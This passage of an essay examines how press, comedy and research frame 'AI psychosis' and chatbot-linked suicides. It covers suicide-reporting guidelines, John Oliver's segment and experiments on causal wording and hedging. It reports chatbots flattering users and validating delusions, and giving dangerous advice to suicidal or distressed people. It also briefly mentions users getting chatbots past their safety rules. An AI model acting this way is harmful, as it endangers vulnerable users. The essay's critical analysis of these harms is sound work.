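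Nielsen and Osler, who work on the philosophy of mental illness, object that the label "AI psychosis" is too broad. They criticise Yeung and colleagues' definition, which includes any psychiatric symptom that starts or gets worse after intense or prolonged use of AI. By that definition, an anxious person who sleeps worse after weeks of late-night chats would have AI psychosis, even though they have not lost contact with reality. Yeung and colleagues call "LLM-induced psychological destabilisation" a more precise term, but kept "AI psychosis" as the catchier name.

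The second objection is that these delusions are new in content but not in form, a distinction Nielsen and Osler borrow from the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers. The belief that a chatbot has chosen you to save the world has new content, but it is a grandiose delusion, which psychiatrists have long known about. Content can also be a poor guide to treatment. People with schizophrenia or Alzheimer's disease may both believe that the neighbours are spying on them, but they need different care. A diagnosis based on the presence of a chatbot could group together patients who have little else in common.

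On the other side, the psychiatrist Adrian Preda uses "AI-induced psychosis" and describes it as a new "complex clinical syndrome". With a recognised category, clinicians would know what to ask about and record, and researchers in different hospitals could count the same thing. The question was still under discussion in August 2026, when *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) asked in its subtitle whether AI psychosis should be "a Distinct Clinical Entity". The paper's reference list includes stories from the New York Times and NPR alongside clinical papers, another sign of how much the press has influenced this debate.

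Hamilton Morrin and his colleagues at King's College London prefer the term "AI-associated delusions". Psychosis can also involve hallucinations and disordered thinking, but the reported cases mostly show only delusions. "Associated" also leaves the cause open, unlike "induced". Their term seems to me the most accurate for the evidence available in 2026. The main themes in their survey of media cases were spiritual missions, belief that a chatbot was sentient or godlike, and romantic attachment.

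The term a reporter chooses can change the number of cases counted from the same records. In the Aarhus records, a reporter who used "AI-associated delusions" would count 11 cases. One who used the broad definition of AI psychosis could count nearly all 38 patients with possible harm, if those patients had used chatbots heavily enough.

In a headline, "AI psychosis" also implies a cause without using a verb. A coder using the causal-language scale would find nothing to score, but most readers will read the phrase like "food poisoning", with the first word naming the cause. It also makes scattered cases sound like a single disease that might spread. In April 2026 the Observer ran the headline "AI psychosis: a mental health crisis for the 21st century", according to the SPIRALS press list. The Stanford researchers had called their subject "delusional spirals", a term that is hardly neutral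 but describes a course of events rather than a disease.

The label has probably done some good as well. A family can search for those two words and find other people with the same experience, which would be much harder with "LLM-induced psychological destabilisation". Nielsen and Osler, who are critics of the label, propose the term "existential drift" for a gradual loosening of someone's sense of a shared reality, with or without delusions.

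### A newspaper's own test

On 30 November 2025 the Guardian reported that ChatGPT-5 "offers dangerous advice to mentally ill people". The newspaper had carried out the research itself, with King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK.

A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist played characters in conversations with ChatGPT, including a suicidal teenager, a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder and a person with symptoms of psychosis. ChatGPT went along with some plainly delusional claims, such as one character's announcement that he was the next Einstein. The Guardian also reported that ChatGPT did better with milder problems, where the clinicians found some good advice and referrals to other help in its replies.

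The headline has the same flaw as Baroness Berger's claim about British teenagers, because this was a simulated-user test in which two healthy clinicians received the dangerous advice. The test used only a few characters, had no repeated runs and included no other chatbot for comparison, so it could show that such failures happen but not how often. The testers also knew what kind of failure they were looking for.

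The transcripts are still alarming. Experienced clinicians are well placed to recognise a bad reply, and larger tests, such as the one in JAMA Psychiatry, found similar failures. But the usual checks on a news story did not apply. When a newspaper covers someone else's study, a reader can compare the article with the paper, and the reporter can ask an outsider whether the study is any good. Here the Guardian had helped to produce the finding, and it had a reason to hope for a striking one, because it might not have run the story, at least not as prominently, if ChatGPT had answered every message well.

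The psychiatrist was Morrin, whose paper on chatbots and delusions had drawn cases from 20 media reports. He then contributed his expertise to a newspaper's test of ChatGPT, which became another press story. The test's transcripts were new, independent evidence about ChatGPT, unlike the recycled cases in some other studies. But a reader who thought separate groups had produced the paper and the test would overestimate how many experts had studied the matter.

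### The rules for reporting suicide

Suicide has its own reporting rules because coverage itself can cost lives. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Association for Suicide Prevention publish a list of 14 recommendations, last updated in 2023. Several of them are especially hard to follow when the story comes from a lawsuit over a chatbot:

| Recommendation | Difficulty in a chatbot lawsuit |
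|---|---|
| Do not reduce a suicide to a single factor | The family's case depends on the chatbot's responsibility |
| Do not describe the method | The complaint may quote the chatbot discussing it |
| Do not report the details of a suicide note | The last messages to the chatbot are often the most powerful evidence |
| Apply caution when interviewing bereaved relatives | The relatives are the plaintiffs and the main source |

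*Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026), from the British helpline charity Samaritans, extends its advice on suicide notes to "similar messages left by a person who has died". A farewell typed to a chatbot seems to fit that description, although the guidelines never mention chatbots. They also warn reporters against speculating about a "trigger". The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention goes further and states that no one takes their life for a single reason.

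A reporter could follow these rules and still hold a company to account. The rules forbid presenting the chatbot as the whole explanation but allow describing it as one possible factor among several. A reporter can also say that a chatbot gave a teenager dangerous information without repeating that information. RTDNA's *Reporting on Suicide*, guidance for American broadcasters, asks journalists to weigh accuracy against the consequences of publishing. It points out that not reporting can also do harm, since communities may then fail to recognise a danger. If a widely used product is giving suicidal people bad advice, that is a strong reason to publish.

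### What the guidance rests on

There is fairly strong evidence that coverage of celebrity suicides can lead to further suicides, which is known as the Werther effect. Samaritans cite a 2020 research summary in which suicides rose by 13% in the one to two months after reports of a celebrity's suicide. When the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. These are before-and-after comparisons, but a rise in the same method is hard to explain as coincidence. The people in chatbot lawsuits are private individuals, so the size of the effect could be quite different. Young people, who feature in many of these stories, seem to be more susceptible. Coverage of people who came through a crisis may be protective, though fewer studies support this.

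Even experts on careful reporting can misreport a finding. Samaritans says that 1,841 more people died by suicide in the United States in the five months after Robin Williams's death in 2014 than in the same months of the previous year. The figure comes from a 2018 study by Fink and colleagues, which compared the deaths with a forecast based on earlier trends, not with the previous year's total.

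*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from 11 countries that compared coverage before and after the release of media guidelines on reporting suicide. Afterwards, stories were 1.33 times as likely to leave out the suicide method (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.53) and 1.56 times as likely to educate readers about suicide and its prevention (1.30 to 1.88), but only 1.16 times as likely to avoid a single-cause explanation (1.02 to 1.33).

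Reporting might have improved anyway over the same years, so the guidelines may have had less effect than these ratios suggest. The smallest of the three improvements was for the rule against blaming a single cause, which matters most in chatbot stories. Journalists can easily delete a sentence about a suicide method, but a single cause is often what makes the event a story. Only three of the studies looked at deaths, too few for Scotti Requena and colleagues to conclude that guidelines prevent suicides.

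*The role of generative artificial intelligence*, a study of press reports in three languages, found that ordinary suicide coverage followed about half of the WHO's guidance on reporting suicide. Chatbot stories may be no worse overall. In the review by Chung and colleagues, 18 of 71 articles included crisis resources. That looks low for something that takes one line to add, but not all of the articles were about suicide, and the coders may have missed helpline boxes outside the main text. The review did not record whether articles described suicide methods.

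### Guidance for chatbot cases

No major suicide-prevention body seems to have published a version of its guidelines for chatbot cases. The closest thing is probably AHCJ's *AI chatbots and mental health* (2025), an hour-long webinar in which two psychiatrists and a reporter discussed how to cover "a new risk" responsibly. The webinar's announcement used the phrase "commit suicide", which Samaritans ask journalists to avoid.

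Existing guidance could meet much of the need with small changes. The International Association for Suicide Prevention's *Best Practices for Medico Legal Professionals Who Work with the Media* recommends that officials who speak to reporters not raise the method of suicide first, because a journalist may take this as a sign of its importance. Lawyers could follow the same advice when they announce a lawsuit, even if the complaint has to include the details.

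Chatbots also create a risk that the older rules were not written for. Stories sometimes explain how a user got a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, because that shows how weak the safeguards were. A suicidal reader using the same chatbot could follow the explanation as instructions. A reporter could write that the safeguards failed, and name the version of the chatbot, without giving the wording that defeated them.

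## Comedy and drama about chatbot harm

The guidelines on reporting suicide address journalists, but some people first hear about deaths linked to chatbots from a comedian. On 26 April 2026 John Oliver spent about half an hour of *Last Week Tonight*, his satirical news programme on HBO, on a segment called "AI Chatbots". Few research papers reach as many people as this segment, which drew more than 2.5 million views on YouTube in under two days, according to Alice, a company that sells safety software for AI systems.

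### What Oliver told viewers

Oliver argued that chatbots "were rushed to market with very little consideration for the consequences". He built his case from a survey, lawsuits, interviews and clips of company executives. Landymore, in *John Oliver Just Took the AI Industry Behind a Shed*, described the executives' clips for Futurism. The A.V. Club's *John Oliver unloads on the companies peddling AI chatbots* and Miers cover much of the rest:

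| Material | Oliver's use of it | What else is known |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | Even a crude program can charm people | Nobody recorded what its most famous user believed |
| A survey of young people | One in eight ask chatbots for mental health advice | Over 90% of those who asked found it helpful |
| A man who believed he had created a new form of mathematics | Chatbots feed delusions | This is a single case |
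| The suicides of Adam Raine and others | Chatbots and their makers are to blame | The accounts come largely from lawsuits, and OpenAI disputes the one about Raine |
| An interview with a man who used a companion chatbot during a difficult marriage | People form real attachments | He said he knew it was "just an AI chatbot" |
| A podcast interview with Alex Cardinell, who runs the companion app Nomi | The app stays in character even in a crisis | He also said it refers users to crisis services when needed |

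Oliver seems to have used the clips of executives fairly. In one from 2023, Noam Shazeer, then head of Character.AI, said the technology was ready for an explosion "right now, not like in five years when we solve all the problems". The blogger Jim Nielsen noted that viewers also got the context, which was that an AI doctor has to be right, but an AI friend is only entertainment, so a company can launch it sooner. Oliver responded that a company that launches before solving its problems will release a product full of them, which follows directly from what Shazeer said.

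In another clip, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted "very problematic parasocial relationships" with AI and said society would have to work out new guardrails. Oliver replied that Altman had "made a dangerous suicide bot" and left everyone else to make it safe. The claim about leaving safety to others is a harsh but recognisable paraphrase of Altman's remarks. But "made a dangerous suicide bot" goes well beyond the evidence and, like the term "AI psychosis", assigns blame without a causal verb.

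Oliver's advice was more measured than his jokes. Creative Collaboration's *John Oliver takes a disturbing deep dive into AI chatbots* (2026) reports that he told parents to ask their children which chatbots they use, and told people prone to mental illness to "treat these apps with extreme caution". He reminded everyone else that an app that sounds like a friend is a machine run by a company that wants a monthly fee. The advice is sensible even if chatbots turn out to cause very little psychosis, because following it takes almost no effort.

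### Miers's criticism

Three weeks later Jess Miers, who teaches law at the University of Akron, published her critique in Techdirt. She and Yeh had already argued, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, that holding companies liable for how they handle mental health could leave users worse off. Oliver wanted more accountability, so Miers was likely to object, but several of her points are good.

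Her best-supported complaint is about how Oliver discussed suicide. He said "committed suicide", which Samaritans ask the media to avoid, and called the companies "suicide enablers". She also says he dwelt on methods and treated chatbots as the cause of deaths that had several causes. The A.V. Club's review supports her point about methods, since it repeats a detail about method from the segment. Comedy doesn't excuse any of this, because vulnerable viewers still hear the same words.

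Miers also objects that Oliver left out the benefits. Oliver cited the survey's finding that one in eight young people had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, but not that 92% of them found the advice helpful, a figure given in Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide*. By these figures, 11 or 12 in every 100 young people had asked and found the advice helpful, and about one in 100 had asked and not found it helpful. A viewer who heard only "one in eight" could easily take it as the share of children in danger.

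But the 92% figure doesn't refute Oliver's main charge, that chatbots flatter people, because someone who enjoys being agreed with will probably call the advice helpful even if it was bad. To find out whether the advice helped, researchers would have to follow the users and compare them with similar people who had no chatbot.

The rest of Miers's evidence of benefit is mostly individual stories, which she distrusts as evidence of harm. One is a comment that begins "It saved my life". According to Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), it came from a reader whose partner had died by suicide, and who valued being able to say that she was suicidal without anyone calling the police. Miers also mentions 30 users of Replika, a companion app, who said it had saved their lives, but she doesn't say how many users were surveyed. The survey covered 1,006 students who used the app, so the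 30 were about 3% of them.

Her point about disclosure is stronger. People hide suicidal thoughts because they fear judgment, job loss or being taken to hospital against their will, and some of them will tell a chatbot. Cardinell says that chatbots usually fill a gap "where there is no one". But Sophie Rottenberg had friends and a therapist, and still confided in ChatGPT before her suicide. According to Michigan Public, her mother believes that without the chatbot, Sophie would have revealed more of her distress to them. Chatbots can fill a gap or take the place of people someone might have confided in, and nobody knows which is more common.

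### Hotlines, heroin and a secretary

Oliver called Cardinell's policy of staying in character a bad answer. Miers defends it, arguing that a sudden block of hotline text can feel like a dismissal and that people take help more readily from a source they trust. She adds that some people, including many LGBTQ+ users, distrust 988, the American crisis line, because a call could bring the police.

Specialists agree with part of this. ChatGPT did recommend 988 to Rottenberg, and Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told Michigan Public that such tools don't connect people to the right help. But Wilcox concludes that someone who intends to die needs a trained human. In Psychiatric Times (2025), a suicide specialist, Dr Whiteside, proposed that a chatbot judge the urgency first and push harder towards human contact as distress rises. This approach is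 gentler than pasting a phone number, but much firmer than leaving the decision to a character in an app. In an acute crisis, the chatbot would offer to connect the user to 988 and share calming steps during the call.

Miers is less convincing on the other hard cases. When Oliver called the heroin suggestion one of the worst pieces of advice possible, she replied that stopping opioids abruptly is dangerous too, and that a refusal or a generic referral might also fail the user. But a chatbot could instead explain that doctors can treat opioid dependence with medicines such as methadone, and help the person find a doctor.

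Miers is right that the ELIZA story has been exaggerated in retellings. In a recording broadcast by the podcast 99% Invisible, ELIZA's creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, says only that his secretary asked him to leave the room after two or three exchanges. No record shows that she thought ELIZA was a person. Miers suggests that the secretary was probably protecting a space where she felt safe, but that is also a guess. Miers also reads Oliver's joke about the episode as part of a stereotype of naive women, though in the lines she quotes, Oliver makes fun of Weizenbaum and imagines the secretary as "creeped out" by him.

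### Have the companies fixed it?

Miers says that Oliver ignored how much chatbots had improved. OpenAI, for instance, consulted more than 170 mental health experts. Other evidence partly supports her. In the long-conversation test that 404 Media covered, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were safer than GPT-4o. But Gemini still gave bad advice in Jonathan Jarry's test at McGill in April 2026, the same month as Oliver's programme. The programme should have told viewers that only some products had improved.

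She also takes the improvement as a sign that the companies were never as careless as Oliver implied. But pressure could equally have caused it, since OpenAI announced its work with the experts after the Raine family sued.

Oliver also made a weak argument when he said that companies' promises to make their chatbots safer seem "like a tacit admission" that the products weren't ready for release. By that reasoning, every safety improvement counts against the company that makes it, and Miers fairly asks whether Oliver wants to punish companies for doing anything at all. American federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later fix to prove that the original product was defective, partly so that companies won't be afraid to fix their products.

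Her final objection is that Oliver wants the government to solve the problem, when the current American health authorities hold unscientific views on vaccines and antidepressants. This objection addresses only part of his proposal. According to *John Oliver Warns AI Chatbots Are Harming Users, Urges Accountability*, from the summary app Particle.news, he said that real enforcement might require making it easier to sue for negligence. Judges and juries, rather than health officials, would decide those cases.

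In a 2016 segment on scientific studies, which Fortune (2016) described, Oliver mocked programmes for reporting an experiment without mentioning that the subjects were rats. "How do you not tell people that?" he asked. By the same standard, a programme about chatbots should tell viewers which examples came from real users in trouble, which came from testers, and which versions of the products each group used. Alice, reviewing Oliver's chatbot segment, noted that a critic could fault it for relying on older models.

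### The programme becomes the news

By the next day, news outlets were covering the segment, and some of their summaries introduced errors that Oliver doesn't seem to have made. The A.V. Club described a teenager who died by suicide and said that "at no point" did the bot break character to share a hotline, citing Cardinell's remark about Nomi. The teenager appears to be Adam Raine, who used ChatGPT, and OpenAI says ChatGPT did direct him to help. Miers discusses Raine's case separately from Nomi's policy. A reader of the review could believe that Nomi, another company's product, was involved in Raine's death.

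Landymore quoted Oliver accurately but added his own list of harms, including murder and "several mass shootings that have been linked to the tech". Particle.news reported that Oliver pointed viewers in crisis to 988 and to international resources. This may be an error, because the Creative Collaboration article ends with a standard note for readers that lists 988 and international helplines, and the app probably attributed that note to the programme.

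A Military.com article, *John Oliver Raises Alarm on AI Chatbots as Experts Warn of Risks*, credits Oliver with the view that AI has "the weakest guardrails" just as more people adopt it. According to Particle.news, Oliver was quoting an AI researcher. If so, the article attributed an expert's opinion to a comedian, which makes it easier for readers to dismiss.

In other respects the Military.com article improved on its source. The segment prompted its writer to interview psychiatrists, psychologists and veterans' groups. Philip Held, a psychologist who studies trauma care for veterans, explained one way a kind reply could do damage. People with post-traumatic stress disorder tend to avoid situations that frighten them, and a chatbot that tells them it's fine to stay at home may strengthen the avoidance that treatment tries to undo. The article also reports that about 60% of veterans who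 died by suicide had no contact with the veterans' health service in the year before. That figure measures gaps in the service's reach, but not how many of these veterans talked to a chatbot.

The story also reached teachers. The AI School Librarian (2026), in *AI Chatbots Are Not Your Students’ Friends*, recommended the segment and warned that "nearly 75%" of teenagers had used AI companions. The Jed Foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* gives the survey figure as 72%, so the rounding is harmless. But she was worried that teenagers were replacing human relationships, and only a third of the users in that survey, or about 24% of all teenagers, had chosen to discuss something serious with an AI companion instead of a person.

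### What experiments on satire have found

Alice's count of 5,328 YouTube comments is the most direct record of how viewers responded, though Alice sells the guardrails that its article recommends. Comments about the effects on users' mental health received 34% of the likes, and those demanding regulation or supporting lawsuits received 25%. These figures show what the most engaged viewers approved of, but not whether anyone changed their mind, because people who already distrusted AI companies were probably the most likely to press "like".

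To measure an effect, researchers have to choose at random who watches. Brewer and McknIght did this in *A Statistically Representative Climate Change Debate* (2017), using a four-and-a-half-minute Oliver segment from 2014. In it he criticises television for pairing one sceptic with one person who accepts climate change, usually the science presenter Bill Nye, then stages a debate between three sceptics and 97 scientists. Viewers were more convinced than people who saw nothing about the climate that global warming is real and that most scientists think so. The effect on their view of scientists' opinions was stronger among people with little interest in the environment, who are the least likely to read about it. Brewer and McKnight had earlier found that clips from the satirical programmes *The Daily Show* and *The Colbert Report* had a similar effect on belief in global warming.

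The comparison group saw no climate coverage, so the experiment can't show that the jokes helped. A news report with the same facts might have worked as well. An experiment with 296 people in January 2016 tested this by comparing Oliver with ABC News on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. People learned about as much from Oliver as from ABC, but the ABC report did more to persuade them that the issue was important.

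Burgers and Brugman found much the same when they pooled 70 results covering 22,969 people for *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion* (2022). People learned more from satire than from messages with no relevant information, but not more than from ordinary news. They enjoyed satire more, but were also more likely to discount it as a joke that needn't affect their opinions. Evidence that satire persuades people in general was limited.

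Viewers' discounting of satire as a joke may help explain why its persuasive effect is so hard to find. *The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news* reports six experiments with 3,139 people. Participants' thoughts and feelings about a satirical message moved their attitudes in opposite directions, and the two effects largely cancelled out. Oliver could therefore have alarmed some viewers while others decided he was only joking, even if the average effect was near zero.

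None of these experiments used a segment about chatbots, so applying their results to Oliver's takes some guesswork. Burgers and Brugman found that satire was more persuasive on television and when aimed at people or organisations, and his attacks on Altman and Shazeer fit both descriptions. They also found that satire was more persuasive among Republicans, who may not have seen much of this segment. Ground News' *John Oliver Says It Shouldn’t Be Hard For A ‘F**king Chatbot’* (2026), a page that sorts coverage of one story about the segment by political leaning, rated every outlet it listed as left-leaning.

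The climate segment also had a scientific consensus to report, so viewers who believed it ended up better informed. Research on chatbots and psychosis has produced no such consensus. Learning as much from comedy as from the news is useful only when the facts are right, and if Oliver can move viewers towards a well-supported claim, he can presumably move them just as far towards a poorly supported one.

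### When nobody claims it happened

In August 2025 the cartoon *South Park* broadcast "Sickofancy", an episode whose title is a pun on sycophancy. Randy Marsh, a cannabis farmer, asks ChatGPT how to save his business, and it praises one bad idea after another. When his wife Sharon tries it with a plan to turn French fries into salad, it praises that too. Oliver's segment had a similar joke, according to a television listing that mentions chatbots encouraging people to open "soggy cereal cafes".

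The two jokes make the same point, but only Oliver presents his example as something that happened. If no chatbot ever encouraged such a cafe, he misinformed his viewers, and a critic could ask to see the conversation. The *South Park* writers made up ChatGPT's lines, and nobody expects a source for them. The episode still describes a real fault well, because researchers have documented chatbots flattering users in much this way, but it doesn't show how often that happens or how many users take the advice.

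A scriptwriter can also decide what would have happened without the chatbot, which the Aarhus researchers could not determine. In the script, a character is fine before he starts using the chatbot and falls apart because of it, and viewers infer the cause from the order of the scenes. No character needs to say that the chatbot caused the harm, and there is no natural place for a qualifier such as "may".

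Drama does not always make chatbots look dangerous. The 2013 film *Her* sympathetically portrays a lonely man's romance with his computer's operating system, even though the software eventually leaves him. When OpenAI presented GPT-4o in May 2024, Altman posted the single word "her". Two years later, the Stanford team found that most of the messages it could trace to a model in its logs of delusional conversations came from GPT-4o.

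## How wording and stories change what audiences infer

Someone glancing at a headline might not notice the difference between "may worsen delusions" and "can worsen delusions", though a trained coder can. Researchers test what audiences notice by randomly giving people different versions of the same text and asking what they believe. Most of these experiments have used texts about vaccines, unemployment figures or made-up diseases, so applying their results to chatbot stories takes some guesswork.

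### Which words readers can tell apart

The Cardiff group tested the wording of its causal-language scale on readers. Adams, Sumner and colleagues (2017), in *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines*, describe four experiments in which people rated or ranked headlines by how far one thing caused another. One headline was "being breast fed makes children behave better". The scale has five levels for claims that two things are related, but readers consistently distinguished only three groups:

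| Readers' group | Typical wording | Steps on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | "makes", "increases" | 7 |
| Can cause | "can make", "can increase" | 6 |
| Moderate cause | "might cause", "linked", "associated with" | 3, 4 and 5 |

Logically, "might cause" raises the possibility of a cause and "associated with" does not, but readers did not reliably see the difference.

This affects the published rates of exaggeration. On the full scale, a press officer who turns "is associated with" into "might cause" has exaggerated by two steps. Adams and colleagues reanalysed the 2011 university data without counting changes that readers would miss. About a fifth of the texts still counted as exaggerated, according to Fradera's (2017) summary in the British Psychological Society's research digest. The original figure for press releases was 33%, or 60 of 182. If Fradera's figure refers to the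 same releases, about 24 of the 60 were exaggerated only in ways that most readers wouldn't notice. Bratton and colleagues note that the reader-based definition lowers the rates of exaggeration, but the link between press releases and news remains.

The Aarhus paper's "may have a negative impact" and PsyPost's "links" are on different steps of the scale, but readers would probably understand them the same way. Readers do notice the difference between "may" and "can", so the university's change from the first to the second counts as exaggeration under either definition.

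### Correlation read as cause

Readers treat "linked to" as a weaker causal claim than "causes", but many still infer causation from it. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, tested this with nonsense words so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. In one study, participants read statements such as "Denoden is associated with a higher risk of Flembers" and chose which was more likely, that Denoden increases Flembers or the reverse. Across several wordings about risk and probability, 82% to 94% of answers made the first thing mentioned the cause, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

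A forced choice between two causal answers could have pushed people into one they didn't believe, so another 100 people got a third option, that some other factor explained both things. Most still said the first thing caused the second when the statement mentioned risk or probability. When the statement said only that "X is associated with Y", 47% chose one of the two causal answers.

Even this version did not offer the correct answer, "can't tell". Saying that a third factor explains both things is also a claim about causes. The percentages therefore probably overstate how many people would assume a cause without prompting, but the strong preference for one direction is hard to dismiss.

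A cautious headline such as "Heavy chatbot use is associated with an increased risk of delusions" is only at step 3, but many readers will still conclude that chatbots cause delusions. This effect could be stronger than it is with nonsense words if readers have already heard about someone who lost touch with reality after using ChatGPT.

*Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* reports that explaining a correlation also encourages people to believe in a cause. News stories about chatbots and delusions usually offer sycophancy as the explanation. This is plausible and worth reporting, but it can make a correlation sound like an established mechanism.

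Sometimes the research paper itself overstates its evidence. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026), quotes the abstract of a study of 194,631 cross-sectional articles. Cross-sectional research measures everything at one point in time and generally can't establish cause. Yet on average, 46% of the articles used causal language in their titles or abstracts, and the yearly share has risen from 20% to 60% since 2000. In an experiment with 1,105 people, readers often took such abstracts as evidence of a cause, so even a news report that repeats the abstract accurately could mislead.

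### Ranges and hedges

People should believe a finding less when it is uncertain, but that is no reason to distrust the scientist who admits the uncertainty. Journalists often fear that audiences who doubt the finding will also distrust the scientist. Researchers usually measure effects on belief and trust with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

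van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The range hardly affected trust in the number, while the vague sentence reduced it substantially (*d* = 0.75).

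Pooling the four experiments showed the same pattern with smaller effects. People's views on immigration also made little difference to how they responded to uncertainty about migration figures. This is mildly encouraging for chatbot stories, since readers may have firm opinions about AI companies.

But participants seemed to notice the presence of a range more than its width. Halving or doubling the range did not significantly change how uncertain they found the number. When the researchers only added a word such as "estimated" or "around", participants didn't register any uncertainty.

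The team also ran a trial on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment answered questions. Adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% to the 3.9% rate made the figure seem slightly less certain (*d* = 0.19) but did not significantly affect trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found similar results with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. A range lowered trust in the number slightly or not at all, and did not change trust in the source.

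Individual readers react differently to a range. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes studies in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

If OpenAI gave a range for its estimate that 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning, a reporter could print it without losing much of readers' trust. But readers couldn't learn from the range whether ChatGPT had made any of those people worse. Van der Bles and colleagues tested how people respond to uncertainty about the size of a number, and they leave uncertainty about the quality of the underlying evidence to future research.

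Hedged wording suits chatbot stories better. In *Framing COVID-19 Preprint Research as Uncertain* (2023), Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues gave 415 American adults a news article from April 2021 about whether people without side effects from a COVID-19 vaccine were still protected. The hedged version used words such as "may" and "could", and in it the scientists admitted they did not know why people reacted differently. Readers of this version found the evidence less certain, as they should have, but they also trusted the scientists and the reporting a little less.

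The hedges, which concerned side effects, also unintentionally lowered average willingness to get vaccinated, from 5.60 to 5.15 on a seven-point scale. This happened even though every version of the article included a scientist's assurance that people without side effects need not worry about whether the vaccine works. Some readers seem to have extended their doubt about side effects to the whole subject. Similarly, a reader who learns that nobody knows whether chatbots cause psychosis might conclude that it is also unclear whether they ever give suicidal people dangerous advice, although researchers have repeatedly documented that they do.

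Hedging lowered trust among the 40% to 56% of participants who were less interested in learning about the limits of research, and had no significant effect on trust among the rest. Ratcliff and colleagues also note that in pre-pandemic studies on cancer and other health topics, readers often found hedged articles more trustworthy, but only when the scientists who did the research raised the doubt. When outside scientists raised it, readers may have seen a dispute among experts. That is a reason to quote Østergaard on the limits of the Aarhus study rather than leave the caveats to a rival or, worse, a chatbot company's spokesperson.

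A follow-up suggests that a few cautious words do no harm. In *Preprints in COVID-19 news coverage*, Wicke, Ratcliff and colleagues (2025) tested an article about booster vaccines on 431 members of the public and 837 students. This time the hedged version used only "may" and "could", without the admission of ignorance, and it had no direct effect on trust, attitudes or intentions. The abstract describes this as "replicating our prior findings", but the earlier study had found effects of hedging. Either the admission of ignorance had caused those effects, or people were less sensitive to doubt about vaccines by October 2021.

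### "Preprint" and "not peer reviewed"

Both articles also had versions that identified the study as a preprint. The label had no direct effect on trust or vaccine attitudes, probably because few people know what the word means. In the 2023 experiment, only 25% gave a definition that matched any of four reasonable ones. The Publication Plan's *What do the public think of preprints?* (2025) reports a study in which 30% of participants, and only 17% of non-students, showed some understanding of the term. Adding a definition to the article barely helped the non-students.

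Some readers thought "preprint" meant that a study had already been reviewed, when it means that the study has not yet been peer reviewed. One participant in *Public understanding of preprints* trusted a preprint more because "it has gone through multiple sets of eyes".

Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle (2022), in *Caution, Preprint!*, tested whether explaining what a preprint is would affect its credibility more than the label alone. They described five real findings from psychology and economics, such as that people dislike sitting and doing nothing, and told participants that the findings came from either preprints or peer-reviewed articles. Without an explanation, people rated the two about equally credible. When the researchers explained that independent experts normally check a paper before publication and had not yet checked these, German students rated the preprints as clearly less credible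 (*d* = 0.70). A larger American study with a shorter explanation found a smaller drop.

| Addition to the text | Belief in the finding or number | Trust in its source | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) | van der Bles and colleagues, pooled |
| Sentence saying the number is uncertain | −0.55 | −0.21 | van der Bles and colleagues, pooled |
| "May" plus scientists' admission of ignorance | −0.26 | −0.22 | Ratcliff and colleagues, 2023 |
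| "Preprint", briefly defined | +0.05 (not significant) | +0.09 (not significant) | Ratcliff and colleagues, 2023 |
| "Preprint", no explanation | −0.18 and −0.14 (not significant) | Not measured | Wingen and colleagues, two studies |
| "Preprint", "not peer reviewed" | −0.21 | Not measured | Wingen and colleagues, American study |
| Short explanation of peer review | −0.25 and −0.33 | Not measured | Wingen and colleagues, American study |

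The figures are values of Cohen's *d*, where a minus sign means less belief or trust. They weaken the paper's main message that readers need an explanation. In the American study, saying only that the preprints were not peer reviewed worked nearly as well as the explanations, and the differences between those versions were not significant. The bare label's −0.14 and −0.18 are also close to −0.21. The most cautious reading is that all these labels lower belief slightly, if at all, and that an explanation may help a little.

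Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues (2025), in *Using Preprint Sources in Science News*, again found no overall effect of the label, but it seemed to increase credibility among people who noticed it, perhaps because they took it as a sign of honesty. The researchers couldn't randomly assign who noticed the label, so those who did may already have differed from the others.

Most readers of a story about a study like MIT's "Your Brain on ChatGPT" probably learn nothing from the word "preprint" alone. A reporter could add "Other scientists have not yet checked this study", which is as short as many explanations of the term and can't be misread to mean that the study passed a check. However, reporters can't count on that sentence to offset an alarming headline.

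### One case against a percentage

One person's story can outweigh a statistic even when both are in the same article. In the American study *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (1980), Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett had people read about a woman who had lived on welfare for many years. Some participants learned that her long stay was typical, and others that it was very unusual. Both groups then judged welfare recipients in general more harshly, and knowing that she was unusual made little difference.

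Gibson and Zillmann (1994) tested a magazine story about carjacking that included how often victims were harmed. When the examples were about drivers who had died, readers overestimated how many carjackings were fatal. Giving precise figures instead of vague ones did little to correct this, and the effect was still present a week later.

In a 2015 meta-analysis of health messages, however, Zebregs and colleagues found that statistical evidence influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. A parent could therefore accept that chatbot-related deaths are rare and still take a chatbot app off a child's phone after reading about one such death.

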